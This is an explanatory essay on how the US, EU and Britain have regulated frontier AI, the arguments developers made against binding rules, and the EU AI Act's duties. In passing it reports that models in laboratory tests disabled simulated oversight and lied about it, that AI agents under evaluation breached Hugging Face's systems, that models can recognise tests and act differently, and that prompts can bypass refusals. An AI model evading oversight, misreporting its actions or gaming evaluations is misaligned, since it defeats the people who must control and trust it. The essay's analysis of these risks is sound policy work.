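# Government responses to frontier AI risk, and why developers' arguments prevailed

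## Frontier AI, its risks and the tools a government has

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, answer questions in medicine or law, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. A few companies build them, and since 2023 the heads of several have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain have mostly responded to such warnings with voluntary promises, disclosure rules or delay.

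A developer is a company that trains a frontier model; far more companies only use one. The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, whose chief executive often appears beside theirs in Washington, designs the chips on which most of them train. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which American organisations produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese ones 24.2%. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, so it is about as close as the field comes to an agreed statement of the science, though its evidence stops before December 2025.

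A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour as rules, and they often cannot explain why a model did what it did or demonstrate that a particular failure will not occur. Engineers can calculate the load at which a bridge will collapse, but no comparable calculation exists for these models. Training also takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as compute, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. This expense keeps the number of developers small, which makes them easier to regulate.

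### Three dangers and the evidence for them

Regulation of frontier AI aims to reduce three risks: people using models to mount cyber or biological attacks, humans losing control of the systems, and ordinary errors causing harm on a large scale. The risk that could do the most harm is not the one with the strongest evidence.

The evidence for cyber attacks is fairly strong. Criminal groups and state-linked hackers already use AI in their operations. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that were already there. In November 2025 a developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in, with humans stepping in only for the main decisions. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI has made attacks more frequent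 or more severe overall, because better detection would also raise the recorded numbers. They added that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) later reported that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

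The evidence on biological weapons so far concerns the knowledge models can provide, not actual incidents. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. But a person who understands a protocol still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps by comparing how far one group gets with the model and another gets with only the internet. Weapons treaties and security laws make it hard to test the real task, so researchers substitute similar but harmless procedures. Early studies found small effects or none, while a later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Bengio and colleagues call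 the evidence mixed, which seems right given how small the early samples were and how fast the models have changed since.

Accidents have the longest record of actual harm, though most individual cases are modest. Models have put non-existent precedents into legal briefs, and in one study they gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Human lawyers and doctors also make mistakes, but a model's faults can spread more widely because a handful of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. A single fault can appear in all of them at once. AI agents, which take actions instead of only producing text as chatbots do, can also cause harm before anyone has checked their output.

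Loss of control is the most contested of the dangers. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Their evidence came largely from laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about doing so. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others consider loss of control itself implausible.

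By September, a panel of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly had studied the Hugging Face breach and found that the three conditions had now come together in a real system. The change from the February report is smaller than it looks, because the panel defines loss of control more widely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel does not predict severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the February report, also co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not independent. Even so, the behaviour has now occurred outside laboratories.

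This kind of uncertainty gives governments what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Regulating early may entrench a useless precaution, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel had warned about waiting in July, saying that clear evidence may come too late for anyone to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

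### Why a market may supply too little safety

No developer wants a catastrophe, and that may be enough to prevent some failures. A customer who gets bad code from one model can switch to another, and models have generally become more reliable, which has helped companies sell them. The problem is harms whose consequences the seller does not bear, which economists call externalities.

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by p, the disaster would do harm H, and the developer would bear a share s of that harm. Society gains from the precaution whenever c < pH, but the developer gains only when c < spH. For example, a precaution that costs $50 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is worth $1 billion to society. It is worth only $20 million to a company that could pay at most $20 billion in damages before going bankrupt,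 so a company that considers only its own finances will not take it. The gap widens with the size of the disaster, because the company's losses are limited to what it owns.

Developers also know things that regulators do not, such as what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. They keep some of this secret for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. But the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they sell, so an official who studies the public models is not seeing the most advanced ones.

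Competition also discourages longer testing. A developer that holds back a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Every developer might prefer that all of them test longer, but none could start alone without taking that risk. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face the same trade-off with one another. This argument from incentives shows that developers have reason to spend too little on safety, but not that they spend nothing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on how well such measures work is still limited.

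### The tools, from promise to prohibition

The tools open to a government run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Voluntary commitment: a developer promises in public to do something, such as testing a model before release, and no authority can enforce the promise as such.
2. Disclosure: a law makes developers publish their safety plans or test results without prescribing how safe a model must be.
3. Incident reporting: developers must tell an authority, usually within a fixed time, when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it.
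4. Independent audit: an outside body with access to a developer's records or models checks whether its safety claims are true.
5. Liability: a developer that causes harm must pay for it, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm beforehand.
6. Licensing: a developer may not train or release a model until an authority has approved it.
7. Emergency stop order: an authority can compel a developer to halt training or switch off a model at once.
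8. Prohibition: a law forbids some kind of AI outright, whatever precautions its makers take.

The order is approximate, since a demanding audit can constrain a company more than a lax licence. The tools also fail in different ways. Liability applies after harm has occurred and requires someone to prove the cause, which is hard when a developer, an application builder and a user have all contributed. Licensing applies beforehand, but the authority needs a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones. Current tests do this badly, partly because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Auditors face the same problem. A stop order depends on the model still running on machines the developer controls, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download. Disclosure requires the least expertise from the state but leaves the most to the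 company's judgment.

Nearly the whole range of government tools was under discussion in Washington in December 2026. AP lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch" that developers would have to preserve. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Governments can also act without such a statute, and for a few weeks a request from the US government had much of the effect of a licensing requirement. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it.

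### Where to draw the line

Most of these tools need to specify which developers they cover, or a student's project would carry the same duties as OpenAI's. Ideally, coverage would depend on how dangerous a model is. Legislators look for something they can count instead, because tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable and a company needs to know whether a law applies to it before it has a finished model to test.

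A compute threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26, the two figures that legislators have favoured. Such thresholds are appealing because a developer can work out the total in advance, but training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. Developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds based on training. A company can also avoid a threshold through distillation, in which it trains its own model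 on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies have used distillation to replicate the capabilities of American models, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, and the new model's total need not include the compute used to train the original. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, since it still applies to models of a given size long after they have ceased to be at the frontier.

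A revenue threshold spares small firms, and an official can check it against a company's accounts. But because it measures the company rather than the model, a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale falls below it, while a large retailer with a harmless model may exceed it. A threshold based on research spending covers the laboratory without sales. However, it depends on what accountants classify as AI research, a corporate group may be able to spread the spending over several subsidiaries, and a cheap imitation of an expensive model falls below it. Legislators can also combine the measures. If the law applies only to companies that exceed every threshold, a company can escape by staying under any one of them, but if exceeding one is enough, the law covers more firms that pose no special danger.

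### What developers say against regulation

Six arguments recur wherever governments propose binding rules for developers. The first is that rules are premature, because nobody yet knows which dangers are real or which precautions work. The second is that rules slow innovation by adding cost and delay to useful products. The third is that China will win if democratic countries hold their own companies back. The fourth is that American state laws conflict, so companies must follow many sets of rules when one national set would do. The fifth is that firms can regulate themselves, since they understand their systems best. The sixth is that investment will move to countries with less demanding rules.

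The fullest scholarly case for the claims that regulation is premature and harms innovation comes from a law professor rather than a developer. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, and that early rules lock in early designs and protect established companies. He thinks general law on fraud, contracts and injury already covers most of what AI can do wrong, and that courts can adapt it case by case. Developers would still be subject to law under this approach, but it relies heavily on damages after the fact, which work least well when a harm is too large for anyone to pay for or too complex to trace.

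Not all developers use these arguments, and those that do have different aims. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation on AI risks. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic has also said any slowdown must preserve America's lead over China, so the argument about China can be part of a call for restraint. Business models also divide the companies. A duty to keep a kill switch is relatively easy to meet for a developer that runs its models on its own servers, but close to impossible for one that gives the weights away.

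When such arguments succeed, critics often speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence makes regulation serve the industry at the public's expense. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while the public's stake is spread thinly over millions of people, so the companies are far more likely to organise. Dickinson concludes that legislators should write fewer rules for AI, because the largest technology companies will bend them to their own advantage. Someone who wants strict regulation can use the same theory to explain why so little of it exists. Because the theory can explain both outcomes, it has to be applied carefully. Showing capture requires evidence that developers' influence produced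 a law and that the public came off worse, not only that the law suits developers.

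## 2023: developers ask for rules and governments accept promises

Three public appeals brought frontier AI to the attention of governments within ten weeks in the spring of 2023. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technology. It appeared on 22 March, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. None of the leading developers paused this training.

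On 16 May Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry, in testimony specific enough for a legislature to act on. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, signed it, but the statement proposed no measures and so committed its signatories to nothing.

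### A request for licences

At the May hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other machines. He also wanted independent experts to audit whether a model met those standards.

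Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, followed by monitoring from an agency with the power to recall a system. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself. She pointed out that regulators already had authority in their own fields. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because the same model can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. Her point is a good reason to regulate general-purpose models directly, since a developer cannot know what every customer will do when it releases a model.

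Altman told Hirono that licensing was meant for models much more powerful than those of 2023, and that he was not sure how soon they would arrive. His proposal would therefore not have stopped OpenAI from selling any of its existing products. OpenAI had also lobbied in Brussels to keep its models out of the strictest category of the EU's planned law.

### How licensing would work

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out in detail what a licensing system would contain. The 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they did not write on behalf of their employers. The contributors argued that regulation had to begin before a product reached the market because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in training, safeguards on a released model can fail, and capabilities spread quickly. Meta had announced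 its LLaMA model in February 2023 and given the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

The system would start with AI researchers, safety experts, academics and consumer representatives agreeing on standards for careful development, which governments could later turn into law. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers test each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would then test it, with enough time and access to do more than a superficial check.

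Next, the regulator would need to know who was building what. Developers would register and report on their models and methods, auditors would examine their records, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers to the authorities. The regulator would have to keep this information secure, since details of how a frontier model works would be worth stealing.

A developer would need a licence to deploy a model and perhaps another to develop it. The deployment licence would allow the developer to release the model widely once it had shown that the model met the standards. The development licence would apply before training, and might require the developer to protect its model weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of the planned training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because a model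 can leak before release and because companies use models internally that they may never sell.

The conditions of release would depend on the test results:

- If the tests gave no sign of severe risk, the developer could release the model without special restrictions.
- If they were inconclusive, it would limit who could obtain the weights and watch for new dangers for perhaps 12 months.
- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, it might check customers' identities or block certain applications. One example was an assistant that could help to design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them.
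- If no safeguard could contain a severe risk, it would keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

Supervision would continue after release. Users find new ways to make a model more capable, such as training it further or connecting it to other software, so a developer would have to repeat the assessment when significant new information emerged. The authority could inspect premises, demand documents, fine a developer or revoke its licence.

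Like Altman, Anderljung and colleagues thought it was too early to require licences. They considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder tools looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. They also conceded that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to use in regulation. A government that licensed nothing in 2023 could therefore still claim to be following the advice of those who had proposed licensing.

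### Whether licences would protect the largest companies

A company that asks for licences may be trying to keep competitors out, since licensing tends to burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose the tests, audits and lawyers needed for a licence cost $20 million. This adds 4% to the cost of a $500 million training run but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. Waiting months for approval also hurts a start-up more, since it may have nothing else to sell. Established developers also employ many of the people who understand the tests, so a regulator is likely to depend on those companies for advice.

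Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and wanted its designers to counteract this. They proposed keeping the burden as small as possible, especially for companies with fewer resources, and having the government subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. According to GeekWire, Altman said at the hearing that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. If the law follows this advice, the start-up with the $20 million model needs no licence. The burden falls on companies trying to reach the frontier for the first time, which must already raise hundreds of millions of dollars for training.

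Subsidies and exemptions do not remove the danger that officials will favour companies they know. To address this, the paper suggested involving many interest groups in rulemaking, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between posts and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. These measures are sensible, but they require an agency that can attract people whom the developers also want to hire. The danger is better understood as a reason to restrict licences to the frontier and pay regulators properly than as a reason to reject licences, as venture investors and companies that copy market leaders do.

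### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Marcus had drug approval in mind as a model, and Anderljung and colleagues used it to explain deployment licences. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has tested it properly and satisfied a regulator. Two features of this system would suit frontier AI. The burden of proof lies with the seller, who knows most about the product and profits from it, and the regulator can act before a drug harms patients.

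The kind of evidence used to approve medicines is harder to produce for frontier models. A medicine has a fixed composition and a stated use, so a trial can compare patients who take it with similar patients who do not. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its abilities can grow after release as people attach new tools to it. Some users will also deliberately look for ways around its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

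The comparison with drug approval also fails on timing, because an AI model can do harm before its release. Someone can steal an unreleased model or misuse it inside the company, whereas an unapproved pill in a warehouse does little harm. Aviation is a closer parallel on this point, since American rules require a special certificate even to test an experimental aircraft and restrict how it may fly. Neither drug nor aviation regulation offers a way to deal with published model weights, which nobody can recall.

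### What governments did instead

In July 2023 the White House accepted eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them.

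The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. This exempted products already on sale and any later model that merely equalled them. The White House's September text for new signatories covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so it also applied to companies behind the frontier.

President Joe Biden added one binding duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and hand over the results of their safety tests. Even a model with 400 billion weights could fall below that threshold. The order gave officials no power to refuse permission for a model. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so Biden could act quickly and his successor could undo the order just as quickly. Donald Trump revoked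 it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues point out.

International summits also produced promises. Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 governments signed a declaration agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in their own countries. The declaration placed no enforceable duty on any developer. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu, none of which had signed the White House commitments. The companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This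 came close to the condition for a licence, except that each company would set its own limit and decide whether it had exceeded it.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since he had always proposed licences only for more powerful systems. But OpenAI's models had improved greatly in those two years, which by his own earlier reasoning strengthened the case for a licensing agency.

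### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. A company got one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

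The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored 13%. The averages for the eight promises differ even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limits and safety tests publicly | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
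| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack the model to find flaws | 35% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The result for marking AI-generated content overstates how well the industry did, because companies that made no such content received full marks. The eight companies that did make it averaged 84%. There are two figures for protecting weights because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text gives Palantir no points for this promise, while the tables give it full marks. By either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

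Companies did best on promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helped advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies had partly promised to do what they would have done anyway.

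A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores are uncertain too, because the evidence came from the companies themselves and nobody inspected their offices or systems. Some promises were so vague that scoring them took considerable judgement. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers had no comparison group of companies that had not signed, so they could not tell whether the commitments had changed anyone's behaviour. They did establish that, more than a year after most companies signed, the public had no reliable way to check whether the commitments were being kept. They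 recommended that future commitments state what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's role and require regular public reports.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a better test than published documents of what a company will do when keeping a promise becomes expensive. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these safeguards were supposed to keep risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not provide them. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models improved faster than the company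 could make them safe. The pledge made no exception for competitors' actions, but Anthropic had kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the pledge with published safety plans, regular risk reports and outside review of some of them. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

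Anthropic faced real competitive pressure, but it already had competitors in 2023, and outsiders valued the pledge because it would apply when pausing would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He credited the company for announcing the change openly and for a policy that had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

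Anthropic's explanation also supports binding rules, because a law that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

The White House obtained another set of promises in September 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for legislation that would require audits and limit the speed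 of progress. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can resume releases whenever it chooses.

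## The European Union's binding law and the effort to narrow it, 2021 to 2026

While the White House was collecting promises from developers, the European Union was already negotiating a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Act has let EU officials demand documents from frontier developers, examine their models and fine them. Developers and several European governments first tried to keep frontier models out of the strictest rules, and later tried to postpone those rules. They partly succeeded, but the main duties for the most advanced models survived.

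### How general-purpose models entered the draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, education and policing. The maker of a high-risk system would have to document how it worked, keep records of its operation and make sure people could oversee it. Most other uses faced light duties or none.

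A model like GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, did not fit this scheme because it had no single use. One customer could build a joke generator on it and another a tool for sorting job applications. Placing the duties only on the customer would make a small company vouch for a model it had not trained and could not inspect, while placing them on OpenAI would make it prepare for uses it had not chosen. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, the Council proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, and left the details for later. Parliament spent the following spring writing separate duties for "foundation models", its name for powerful models trained on large amounts of data.

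### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI began lobbying on the law before most Europeans had heard of the company. Three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and in September it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the paper and quoted from official records of the meetings, which *Time* had obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI conceded in the paper that customers could put GPT-3 to high-risk uses, but argued that the model was not high-risk in itself. It described its own safeguards at length and asked for specific changes. Three of them can be compared with the text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023:

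| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such wording, but a shorter list of duties for foundation models |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its output could falsely pass for human work | No such amendment |
| Exempt tasks such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |

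"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, told Perrigo. The documents show that OpenAI made the requests and that the text moved in the same direction, but not that legislators acted because of OpenAI, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems. Some of the requests were also reasonable, such as an exemption for programs that draft exam questions for a teacher to check, which pose little danger. Parliament still required the makers of foundation models to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it supported the separate category for these models.

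Officials depended on OpenAI for some of their information. At a meeting in March 2023, the company's staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and said that instructions could make the chatbot refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Researchers have shown that certain prompts can bypass such refusals.

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to introduce AI licences and told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the warning. His request and his warning were compatible because the European draft, unlike the licences he proposed, covered products that OpenAI was already selling.

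### The French, German and Italian paper

By autumn 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper, described in Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023), proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Developers would have to write model cards, which give basic information about a model, but the governments opposed what they called "un-tested norms", as TechInformed reported. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology. Christina Montgomery of IBM had taken the same position in the Senate in May, and Senator Hirono's objection to it applies here too.

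The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from AI companies in their own countries, most prominently Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both trained foundation models, so they would have faced the proposed duties alongside their much larger American rivals. Mistral also had a direct connection to French politics through Cédric O, the country's digital minister until 2022, who was an adviser and shareholder. The companies had a motive and access, and the timing fits. But the governments also wanted an AI industry of their own, and this evidence doesn't show how much of the change was due to that wish and how much to the companies' pressure. On 28 November, a group of experts pushed the other way, warning the German government that a law without foundation models would be a historic failure.

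By then the Commission had offered a compromise that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, weakened the rules overall. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties backed by fines, so the three governments lost on their central demand. The final law still resembled their paper in two ways. A code of practice became the usual way for developers to show compliance, and the duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Both features could have arisen without lobbying, because a new regulator has to hire staff before it can investigate, and a code can fill the gap until technical standards exist.

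### The duties as enacted

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the products built on a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as examples.

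The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches this threshold at about 111 billion weights. Legislators set the figure to capture the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies then made such models. A developer can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

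The Act's preamble, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the training-compute threshold as an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model that falls below it. These powers partly answer the objection that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. But the power to designate models helps only if officials notice that a smaller model has become dangerous, which they cannot determine by calculation.

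A developer whose model carries systemic risk has four extra duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets out along with the role of the code:

1. Evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, without undue delay.
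4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

The second duty makes the Act more than a disclosure law, because a developer that publishes an honest account of a risk but does nothing about it breaks the law. The Act still does not create a licensing system, since the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release and the AI Office can challenge that decision later.

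### The code of practice

The four duties are short and don't specify, for example, how often to test a model or how much risk is too much. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and report to the AI Office on each covered model.

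Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the code did not free Meta from any legal duty. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that a company outside the code has to comply in some other way, and it has to persuade the AI Office with its own evidence. This is the main difference from the White House commitments of 2023, which placed no duties on companies that did not sign. The code shares one weakness with the Seoul commitments because each company proposes its own limit for acceptable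 risk, but in Europe an official can reject that limit.

### Calls for delay and the Omnibus

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, sent the Commission an open letter asking for a two-year pause of the Act's rules on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The Commission refused within days, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as scheduled. After asking for the delay, Mistral signed the code of practice based on those rules.

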